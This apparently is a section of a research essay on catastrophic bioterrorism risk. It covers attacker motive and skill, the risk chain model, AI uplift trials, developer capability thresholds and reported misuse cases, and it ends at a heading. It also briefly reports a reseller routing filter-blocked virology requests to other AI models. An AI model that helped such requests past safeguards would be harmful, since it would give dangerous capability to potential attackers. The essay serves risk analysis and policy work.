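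Jenkins also pointed to a trend in which the worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001. This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because an arson attack on a cinema in Abadan, Iran, killed several hundred people in 1978. Even on Jenkins's figures, chance could produce the pattern. If nothing had changed, the worst attacks of the four decades would be equally likely to fall in any of 24 orders. Two of these put the 1970s lowest and the 2000s highest, so the pattern would appear one time in 12. No attack since September 11 has killed as many people. The Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023, one of the deadliest since, killed about 1,200.

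The attacks refuted Jenkins's maxim as a general rule, because some organised groups clearly do want thousands of deaths. They did not show that any of these groups wants everyone dead. In 2002 an al-Qaeda spokesman claimed a right to kill four million Americans, but al-Qaeda also wanted Muslims to live under its version of religious law. A contagious disease would be a poor weapon for that, since it would spread to the people the group claimed to be fighting for. Such a group might still use one if it misjudged how far the disease would spread.

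Jenkins has remained sceptical about the most extreme scenarios. In Jenkins and Lauder's *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat*, he calls the danger of terrorists building a nuclear bomb overblown, while John Lauder, a former intelligence official, disagrees. Jenkins's 2006 chapter suggests why analysts may overestimate such threats. They often start from a weakness in society and then invent a terrorist to exploit it. When they plan an operation as the terrorists would, many exotic attacks look unattractive or too difficult. Real groups also keep returning to familiar methods, such as vehicle bombs.

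### Are the people who could do it the least likely to want to?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a different reason for the lack of catastrophic attacks. He argues that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and that people with the ability may be less likely to have the motive. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Very few such people want to kill millions. A disturbed loner might want to, but lacks the skill.

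Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by guiding the loner through work that only an expert can do now. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as this becomes possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years and across millions of people.

Studies of terrorists' education seem to contradict him. In a 2003 paper, the economist Alan Krueger and the Middle East scholar Jitka Malečková found that 47 percent of 129 dead Hezbollah militants had at least attended secondary school, compared with 38 percent of Lebanese people of similar age. The social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that 69 percent of the violent Islamists whose education they could trace had been to university, many to study engineering. Torres cites a similar finding about the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist group whose largest demographic was "well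 educated" and "technologically literate" men.

Amodei acknowledges this evidence in a footnote and says it is compatible with his claim. If an attack takes a lot of ability, those who succeed will have it, even if most people who want to attack do not. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita made a related argument in 2005, using a formal model to show that terrorist organisations would pick their most capable volunteers. The economists Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi found that Palestinian groups gave the more important targets to older and better educated suicide bombers, who also failed less often.

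As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a tenth of a population of one million is skilled, and that unskilled people are five times as likely as skilled people to want to carry out an attack.

| | Skilled | Unskilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Willing to attack | 10 | 450 | 460 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 0.5% | |
| Expected successful attackers | 5 | 2.25 | 7.25 |
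| Expected number if everyone had a 50% chance | 5 | 225 | 230 |

Skilled people make up 69 percent of successful attackers but only 2 percent of those who want to attack. A researcher who studied only successful attackers would conclude that education makes people more violent. If a tool gave everyone who wants to attack the skilled group's chance of success, about 32 times as many would succeed.

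By the same arithmetic, Amodei's fear does not depend on a negative correlation between skill and willingness to attack. If skilled and unskilled people were equally willing, at one in 10,000, the tool would still multiply the number of successful attackers by about nine, because there are so many more unskilled people. A negative correlation would make the increase larger.

Selection does not explain all the evidence. Krueger and Malečková also looked at opinion polls of ordinary Palestinians, whom no organisation had selected, and found that support for attacks on Israeli targets did not fall as education rose. This counts against a negative correlation between education and political violence, although approving of an attack is very different from carrying one out. These studies also do not cover people like Amodei's loner, who is closer to a school shooter than to a Hezbollah recruit.

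Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that disturbed people may not use a biological weapon even if they could. Preparing an attack might take months, and many of them lack the patience. A disease could also infect the attacker, cannot easily target particular people, and does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. He considers this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and one attacker would be enough.

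He also observes that mass murder follows fashions. Serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings were common in the following decades, but no change in technology explains the shift. If he is right that murderers copy one another, the number of people willing to use a biological weapon could rise quickly after somebody used one successfully.

### How often do airline pilots crash on purpose?

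Airline pilots provide rare evidence of how often trusted people misuse lethal means. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Lubitz had a history of depression and had hidden from the airline that doctors considered him unfit to work.

Between 1997 and 2026, official investigators concluded that a pilot had deliberately crashed a passenger flight in at least two cases, Germanwings and a Mozambican airliner on which 33 people died in 2013. There are five more suspected cases:

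- SilkAir 185 in 1997 and EgyptAir 990 in 1999, where national investigators disagreed with one another.
- Malaysia Airlines 370, which disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board. The captain had practised a route over the southern Indian Ocean on a home simulator, according to ynet's *From MH370 to Germanwings* (2026), but nobody has established a motive.
- China Eastern 5735, which crashed in 2022 and killed 132 people. American data released in May 2026 show that somebody cut off the fuel in mid-flight, as The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash points to a deliberate fuel* describes. An analyst quoted by Regan (2026), in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, saw no sign of an attempt to restart the engines. China has not published a final report.
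- Air India 171 in 2025, which killed 260 people. Khaleej Times' *Air India flight 171 crash* (2026) relays an Italian newspaper's claim that investigators blame the captain, whose father rejects it. India still had not issued a full report in August 2026, according to *Indien* (2026), on the German aviation site aero.de.

The number of pilots is less certain. The training company CAE estimated that there were about 290,000 airline pilots in 2017, and there were fewer in the 1990s. An average of 250,000 over 30 years gives 7.5 million pilot-years. The rate is then

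2 ÷ 7,500,000, or about one deliberate crash per 3.8 million pilot-years,

and with all seven cases it is about one per 1.1 million. Two events are very few, and the usual 95 percent interval for a count of two runs from about one per 31 million to one per million.

These figures omit failed attempts. On 30 September 2026 a pilot on a flydubai flight to Tel Aviv stabbed the other pilot and apparently tried to crash the aircraft before passengers and crew stepped in, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Pilots At The Controls* (2026). ynet's *flydubai attacker may have shut down engines during 16,000-foot plunge, report says* (2026) cites an Italian report that the attacker had first tried another plan. In 2023 an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of a Horizon Air flight tried to cut its engines. Adding these two attempts to the seven crashes gives one case per 830,000 pilot-years.

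Over a 30-year career, the rates for completed crashes come to between one pilot in 125,000 and one in 36,000. That is 8 to 28 times Bostrom's guess of one person in a million. In Sotos's formula, these rates would give a civilisation with 180,000 scientists able to destroy it a median survival time of 4 to 15 years.

The rate at which pilots deliberately crash aircraft shouldn't be applied to weapons of mass destruction, mainly because the motives differ. Lubitz seems to have wanted to die, and a suicidal person doesn't need a weapon that kills millions. Crashing an aircraft also takes minutes and no special preparation, so a pilot can do it during a brief crisis. Someone making a biological weapon would have months in which to recover, give up or get caught. Both differences suggest that the rate for weapons of mass destruction would be much lower.

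Other differences suggest that the pilot data may understate the danger. Airlines check their pilots' health and usually put a second pilot in the cockpit, whereas a cheap weapon would be available to people who work alone and have never been checked. We also cannot tell from the pilot data who would be drawn to a far larger death toll, because an airliner carries a few hundred people at most. At Columbine, Harris and his accomplice placed bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria, but the bombs failed, so they killed 13 people.

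## Whether many weak actors or a few strong ones are the greater danger

The Columbine killers wanted to kill hundreds of people but lacked the skill. A government laboratory would have the skill, but governments seldom want to kill at random. Estimating the danger therefore requires both the number of actors who would try and each one's chance of success. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple mathematical model to compare the danger of biological attacks from large numbers of poorly resourced people, such as amateur "biohackers", with the danger from a handful of powerful actors, such as hostile governments.

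### The risk chain model

A risk chain is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. In this model it runs from the intention to attack to a biological event, and an actor who fails at any of the N steps fails altogether. Each actor has a certain amount of power, x, a single number that stands for resources and ability. The chance of passing one step is

p(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 × tanh(g × (x − x₀)),

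where x₀ is the difficulty of the step and g sets how sharply the chance rises with power. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so p runs from 0 to 1. An actor whose power equals the difficulty has an even chance. Far below that point the chance is close to zero, and far above it the chance is close to one, so the graph is an S-curve.

If the steps are equally hard and independent of one another, the chance of passing all of them is p(x)^N. Sandberg and Nelson assume that power follows a power law, which means that the number of actors with power x is proportional to x^(−a) for some constant a. If a is 2, actors with ten times as much power are 100 times rarer. The expected number of successful attacks by actors with power x is then proportional to

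x^(−a) × p(x)^N.

The first part makes weak actors the greater danger because there are so many of them, but the second points to strong actors, increasingly so with each extra step.

The paper has three main results:

- If an event happened, a highly powered actor would probably be behind it, even though weaker actors are far more numerous.
- As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source.
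- If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do.

### A million weak actors and ten strong ones

Suppose that a million weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of passing each step, and ten strong actors each have a 0.9 chance. With six steps, the expected numbers of successes are

1,000,000 × 0.1⁶ = 1 for the weak, and

10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.3 for the strong.

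The strong actors account for 84 percent of the expected successes, although the weak actors outnumber them 100,000 to one. With three steps, the expected number of successes would be 1,000 for the weak actors and 7.3 for the strong ones.

A strong actor is nine times as likely as a weak one to pass any given step, and therefore 9^N times as likely to pass all N steps. Weak actors, however, outnumber strong ones 100,000 to one. With five steps, a strong actor is 59,049 times as likely to succeed, which is not enough to offset the difference in numbers. With six, it is 531,441 times as likely, which is more than enough. Going from six steps to five, for example because attackers can buy something they once had to make, could therefore make weak actors the greater danger.

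Help that makes each step easier has a similar effect. If the weak actors' chance per step doubled to 0.2, their expected successes over six steps would rise by a factor of 2⁶ = 64. On the S-curve, the same increase in power would raise the strong actors' chance per step only from 0.9 to about 0.95, and their expected successes would rise from 5.3 to 7.5. A tool that everyone can use therefore helps weak actors far more than strong ones, because the strong have little room to improve.

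The example has only two groups, so it leaves out everyone in between, including the disgruntled postdocs in the paper's title. Suppose there are also 1,000 people with an even chance at each step.

| Steps | Successes by 1,000,000 weak actors | Successes by 1,000 middling actors | Successes by 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 63 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 31 | 5.9 |
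| 6 | 1 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

With five or six steps, the people in the middle are the greatest danger. This result depends on the invented figure of 1,000, but it fits the FBI's account of the 2001 anthrax letters, in which a trained scientist at a government laboratory acted alone. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* also places the greatest emerging threats in the middle, among insiders, unethical tinkerers and proxies that states secretly support.

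### When one step is much harder than the rest

If the weak actors still have a 0.1 chance at five of the six steps but only one chance in 100,000 at the sixth, each has one chance in 10 billion of finishing. The expected number of successes among a million of them is then 0.0001. Doubling their chance at each of the five easier steps would multiply this by 32, to 0.0032. Even perfect help with those five steps would raise each person's chance to only one in 100,000, because everyone would still have to pass the sixth.

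This limit applies to each person's chance of success, not to the total number of successes. If a million people each had a one in 100,000 chance, ten would be expected to succeed. The hardest step therefore protects the world only if it is hard enough for the number of people trying.

Doubling the chance of success at any step doubles the total chance, but some steps have more room to improve than others. A step with a 0.1 chance can improve tenfold at most, while the sixth step could improve 100,000-fold. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett, Sandberg and colleagues (2018) reach the same conclusion about publishing research. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous one to reveal. They add that this piece may be a technique or tacit knowledge instead of an experimental result.

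### What the model assumes

Multiplying the chances of success at each step is valid only if the steps are independent, but people who are good at one part of a scientific project are usually good at others. The model allows for some of this, because power raises the chance at every step, but the example with a million identical weak actors does not. Suppose instead that 100,000 of the million could pass every step and the other 900,000 could pass none. The average chance at each step would still be 0.1, but 100,000 actors, instead of one, would succeed at all six steps. Real groups must lie somewhere between these extremes, so multiplying a mixed group's average chances underestimates the danger it poses.

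Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, applied a five-step chain to an experiment in which people wrote attack plans with or without a chatbot. He treated experts' accuracy scores as chances of success, multiplied them across the steps, and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, which implies overall chances of success of 0.5 and 1.7 percent. An average improvement of only 28 percent per step would account for the whole difference. Walsh presents the calculation as notional, and the experiment had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. A high score for a written plan also doesn't show that someone could carry it out. He warns that chains may oversimplify, since some real plots would skip steps.

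The example assumes that all the actors want to attack. A million willing attackers is 125 times Bostrom's guess of 8,000, and few powerful organisations want to cause a pandemic. If each of the ten strong actors had a 1 percent chance of being willing, there would be 0.1 willing strong actors on average. The table changes only the number of willing actors and keeps the chances per step at 0.1 and 0.9.

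| Willing weak actors | Willing strong actors | Largest number of steps at which the weak are the greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 8,000 | 0.1 | 5 |

Cutting the number of willing weak actors by a factor of 125 moves the boundary by only two steps, and making both corrections leaves it unchanged. Intent therefore matters less to the comparison than the number and difficulty of the steps, but it greatly affects the size of the danger. With 8,000 weak actors and 0.1 strong ones, the expected number of successes for the six-step chain falls to about 0.06, from 6.3 in the original example.

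**No policing.** The police might catch an attacker at any step, and a large group is easier to notice than one person. Suppose each step carries a 10 percent risk of arrest for a lone weak actor and a 30 percent risk for a strong organisation. Over six steps, the expected number of successes falls from 1 to 0.53 for the weak actors and from 5.3 to 0.63 for the strong organisations, which lose nearly all their advantage. This effect would apply to an organisation like Aum Shinrikyo but hardly to a government, which controls its own police.

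Attackers can also respond to obstacles by looking for a way round a hard step or switching to another plan. When the US National Academies reviewed the government's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, they objected that it treated the deliberate choices of terrorists and defenders as random events. A model that gives each step a fixed chance of success leaves out this ability to adapt, which probably makes clever and well-funded attackers look weaker than they are. It also leaves out repeated attempts, which a rich organisation can afford more easily than a lone amateur. A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* counts attackers separately from the attempts each one makes, and the same change would improve the biological model.

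The examples so far count successful attacks, not deaths. With three steps, the weak actors have 137 times as many successes as the strong, but the strong would cause more deaths if each of their successful attacks killed more than 137 times as many people. That is quite possible if the weak mostly cause local outbreaks and a state weapon causes a pandemic.

### Montague's hardest step

Michael Montague, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that one step is so hard that it rules out weak actors. In his 2023 paper, *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, he considers only biological agents that could cause a global catastrophe. He argues that such an agent must be able to spread by itself over large areas and be new to the defenders, and that its developers must have built it like any other technology, through repeated rounds of design and testing.

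His argument depends on how hard it is to predict an agent's spread. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 25 genes, while the humans it infects have about 27,000, and their behaviour also affects spread. He concludes that at least 99 percent of how an agent spreads depends on its surroundings, so nobody could predict its spread from its design. He compares the problem to solving Y = X + 7 with no other information, which even a superintelligent AI could not do. Developers would have to test for spread in realistic conditions, and test again after every change. He judges this to be tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

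Montague argues that only an actor that was both malicious and rich could make a new agent that spreads by itself, so he dismisses small groups, lone attackers and accidental invention. He also thinks that states mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves organisations of middling size, and his examples are Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneesh movement, which carried out the Oregon salad bar attack. These examples are unconvincing because neither group came close to making such an agent. If the hardest step is as hard as he thinks, groups like these could not manage it either, and almost nobody outside a government would be a danger.

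Montague begins by summarising the risk chain model inaccurately. He writes that Sandberg and Nelson found weak actors, taken together, to be "the bulk of the danger", but the first result in their abstract is nearly the opposite, that a highly powered actor would probably be behind any event. Weak actors overtake strong ones only as the number of steps falls. The mistake is surprising, since Montague thanks both of them for criticising earlier versions of his theory, but it barely weakens his argument. One very hard step favours strong actors on either reading, so he is extending their first and third results rather than overturning them.

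The more serious weakness is that he doesn't measure how hard the hardest step is. Suppose "tens of thousands of times harder" means that a weak actor's chance falls from 0.1 to one in 100,000. A million weak actors with perfect help on every other step would then average ten successes, as in the example above. If the step were ten million times harder than the others, they would average 0.01. His range therefore includes both a serious danger and almost none. Bostrom's 8,000 willing people would average 0.08 successes at the easier end, so Montague's conclusion is more likely to hold if few people want to attack.

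An attacker could also avoid the testing by using a disease already known to spread. Montague accepts this but replies that such an attack would be less dangerous, because doctors would know how the disease spreads and how to treat it, and might have a vaccine. That is reasonable for some diseases, but it applies less to places with weak health services, and it does not rule out mass casualties. His argument also excludes inventing a catastrophic agent by accident, but not the accidental release of one that a state had developed on purpose.

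### Who carries most of the risk?

Some effective altruists who work on biosecurity take the opposite view and assign most of the risk to poorly resourced attackers. They think such attackers have achieved little so far because the attacks are technically difficult, and that plenty of people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. They expect AI to make the means more available.

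They are less worried about deliberate attacks by states. Most state programmes preferred weapons that do not spread from person to person, since a contagious one could infect the country that used it. The Soviet Union did work on contagious diseases, but using such a weapon is a much bigger step than building it. On this view, most of the danger from state programmes comes from accidents and unauthorised releases.

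This is a good argument that strong actors are rarely willing, but it does not settle which group is the greater danger. In the earlier table, reducing the number of willing strong actors from 10 to 0.1 moved the boundary only from five steps to seven. Strong actors can also cause harm by accident, as in the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk.

Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who write that the AI safety field is "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus. They warn that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups badly under-examined. Their warning is about how researchers divide their attention, so individuals could still pose a real danger.

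Published opinion leans the other way, at least about outsiders. *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology* found that 40 percent of the articles it covered named hackers and biohackers as the most probable outside threat. The articles were few, date from 2013 to 2019, and may have repeated one another. The figure therefore reflects what people worried about and is very weak evidence about who is dangerous.

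GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates, with high uncertainty, that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. Over ten years, the chance would rise from about 1.5 percent to almost 10 percent. The estimate leaves misuse by states for separate analysis, so it cannot show which kind of actor is the greater danger.

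Most of the disagreement is about how many hard steps remain and how quickly they are getting easier. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the barriers to a biological attack are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them. Until someone can measure these barriers, the model supports a conditional answer. If an attack still takes many steps, or one very hard step, the main danger comes from skilled insiders, large organisations and states. If the steps become few and easy, it comes from the many weak actors.

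The answer affects policy. Montague wants governments to put less effort into restrictions on access to biological tools, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and more into intelligence that could detect a large weapons programme. He is right that a rich organisation could get round the screening. But if a control added a step that weak actors passed one time in ten and strong actors nine times in ten, it would cut weak actors' successes by 90 percent and strong actors' by 10 percent. Screening is therefore useful to the extent that the danger comes from weak actors, and intelligence work is a better way to find strong ones.

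Lewis and colleagues argue that what scientists should publish also depends on who might attack. If the only likely attackers are few and sophisticated, researchers can share findings that are easy to rediscover, because those attackers probably know them already and defenders may benefit. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy finding can be risky, because many of them may not have been able to discover it alone.

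## What AI gives to people without expertise

In Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain model, a tool that makes every step easier helps weak attackers far more than strong ones. Whether AI is such a tool depends on its uplift, which is how much better a person can complete a task with AI than with other available resources. Researchers usually compare AI with the internet, since search engines, textbooks and videos already teach a great deal.

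Studies report uplift as either a ratio or a difference in percentage points, which can give very different impressions. If AI raised beginners' success rate from 1 to 3 percent, the difference would be only two percentage points, but three times as many beginners would succeed.

### Knowledge tests, planning exercises and laboratory trials

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves out |
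|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model answers questions about biology, and researchers compare its score with experts' scores | Whether the model has the knowledge | Whether a beginner could get that knowledge out of it and act on it |
| Planning exercise | People write a plan with or without AI, and experts grade it | Whether AI improves the plan | Whether anybody could carry the plan out |
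| Laboratory trial | Beginners do practical work with or without AI | Whether AI improves hands-on skill | Getting materials, staying hidden, and everything after the laboratory |

Knowledge tests are quick and easy to repeat, but they have lost much of their value. Companies once used them to rule out danger, because a model that knew less than the experts could hardly replace one. However, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A score that high can't rule out danger, and it doesn't show how much the model would help a beginner.

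Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help beginners with computer-based biology tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did even better alone, so testing a model by itself overstates what a beginner gains now, though the gap could shrink as people learn to use the models.

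Planning exercises come closer to a real attack. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. With groups this small, one unusually good planner can shift the average. Even so, Anthropic was the only one of the seven developers compared in the paper that had reported such a trial.

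### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Earlier studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

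Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without filters to block dangerous requests. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials they needed. The five tasks resembled parts of building a virus from a known genetic sequence and used a virus not known to cause disease. Assessors did not know who had used AI.

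Before the trial began, the researchers chose as their main measure the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. Chance could easily explain the difference.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more of the AI group than of the others. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

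Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. If AI had really doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have missed the effect almost two times in three.

Even a modest gain could matter if it applied at every step of a long chain. Over six independent steps, a factor of 1.42 per step would multiply the chance of success by

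1.42⁶ ≈ 8.

If gains multiplied from step to step, the plausible range for one step would widen to between a sixth of the original chance of success and more than 300 times that chance. But the trial gives no sign that gains build up this way. The researchers estimated that people with AI were 1.32 times as likely to finish all three core tasks, which is no higher than the estimate for one typical task, and the raw results favoured the group without AI.

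Participants said little to suggest that AI had replaced a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group was less convinced that the models were helping in the eighth week than in the second, and the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most technical choices. This fits the view that people learn tacit knowledge more easily from demonstration than from text.

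Even with no AI and no teacher, about one beginner in 15 in the internet group completed the core tasks. More than half learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. If one in 15 of Bostrom's 8,000 willing people could complete the core tasks, that would be about 500 people. But the participants were mostly science students, and the researchers gave them a laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project.

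Other features of the trial may have made AI look less useful than it could be. About 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. A determined person could also spend much longer than eight weeks learning to use the models.

### What the forecasters got wrong

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result.

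| | Completed core tasks, internet only | Completed core tasks, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do something every day forget how hard it was to learn. The comparison is rough because it included only 17 virologists.

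The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They then considered a hypothetical repeat of the experiment in which 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 percent of the others did. Their median rose to 0.7 percent, only about double their first estimate, even though the AI group was five times as likely to succeed. They evidently thought that other obstacles would still stop most attackers.

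### Have later models changed the result?

The trial tested models that are now several generations old. The first ones included Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

There have been signs of progress since then. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This is strong evidence that a model can contribute ideas to experimental biology, but weaker evidence about beginners, since professional scientists did the practical work.

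In spring 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview through two uplift trials, automated tests and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it. In planning work, biologists with doctorates who had AI help scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The participants were experts writing plans, so the result does not show what beginners could do in a laboratory.

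Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 153-person trial with 2026 models. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. This time their forecasts may be too low, because AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

### What it means to cross a threshold

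AI developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, as Anthropic explained when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It crosses the "CB-2" threshold if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

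Anthropic has placed several 2026 models between CB-1 and CB-2. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and in September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

These judgements are getting harder to make. Anthropic called its decision that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore be dangerous when used by skilled people before it reaches CB-2. Anthropic's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* cites the risk of misuse for weapons or cyberattacks as a reason for not releasing the company's strongest models to everyone without safeguards.

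*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that several developers say their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. It also says that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years.

Developers add safeguards when they can no longer rule the danger out, so crossing CB-1 doesn't mean that a trial has shown beginners making weapons. This caution is sensible when a mistake could be very harmful. The laboratory trial estimated the average gain for ordinary beginners using mid-2025 models, while a threshold is a judgement about what a newer model might make possible.

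### From uplift to the risk of an epidemic

GovAI estimated that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1 percent. This estimate depends on the assumption that AI would enable an extra 10 percent of people with a first degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help them write a satisfactory attack plan. The number of people able to carry out the work would then rise from about 89,000 to 981,000.

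The mid-2025 models probably fell short of this. In the laboratory trial, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better, so a gain of 10 points is unlikely, even on tasks easier than those GovAI had in mind. Newer models might do better.

The estimate also depends on how many capable people would try. GovAI's figures imply that each of the 981,000 has, on average, about a one in 19 million chance of trying in a given year, and that one attempt in five would start an epidemic. If everyone willing acted within a year, Bostrom's guess would mean that one person in a million tried, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 20 percent. GovAI's own range, from 0.15 to 13 percent, is almost as wide as the gap between these two estimates.

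### Five cases of suspicious research

AI companies' records provide some evidence of who asks models for dangerous help, which trials cannot provide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and said it was not claiming that the users, all working scientists, intended harm.

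- Virologists used a service that gave them hidden access from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. One request was for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous, at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked it, and the service's developer later sent such requests to other companies' models.
- A researcher spent several weeks planning and analysing work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work on Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judged that most of the help was clerical.
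- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application about a family of viruses in roughly an hour. The research aimed to weaken a virus, so the filters allowed it, but the findings could also help someone who wanted the opposite.
- A researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated aim was to develop medicines.
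- A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme asked Claude to keep the identities of some of them vague in progress reports.

Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* overstates the evidence, because Anthropic had not established that anybody was working on a weapon. The article quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation". The same experiment may lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a scientist in a secret programme may not know its purpose.

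The five cases provide little evidence about unskilled attackers, because the users already had training, colleagues and in some cases access to dangerous viruses. They are closer to the skilled insiders and state laboratories in the risk chain model than to Amodei's disturbed loner. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such work is. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

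In the first two cases, the filters stopped the work or confined it to weaker models. In the other three, the filters mostly let the work through, because Anthropic had designed them to keep beginners from making known weapons, and these users were experts working on new problems. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

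### A pre-mortem for the first AI-enabled attack

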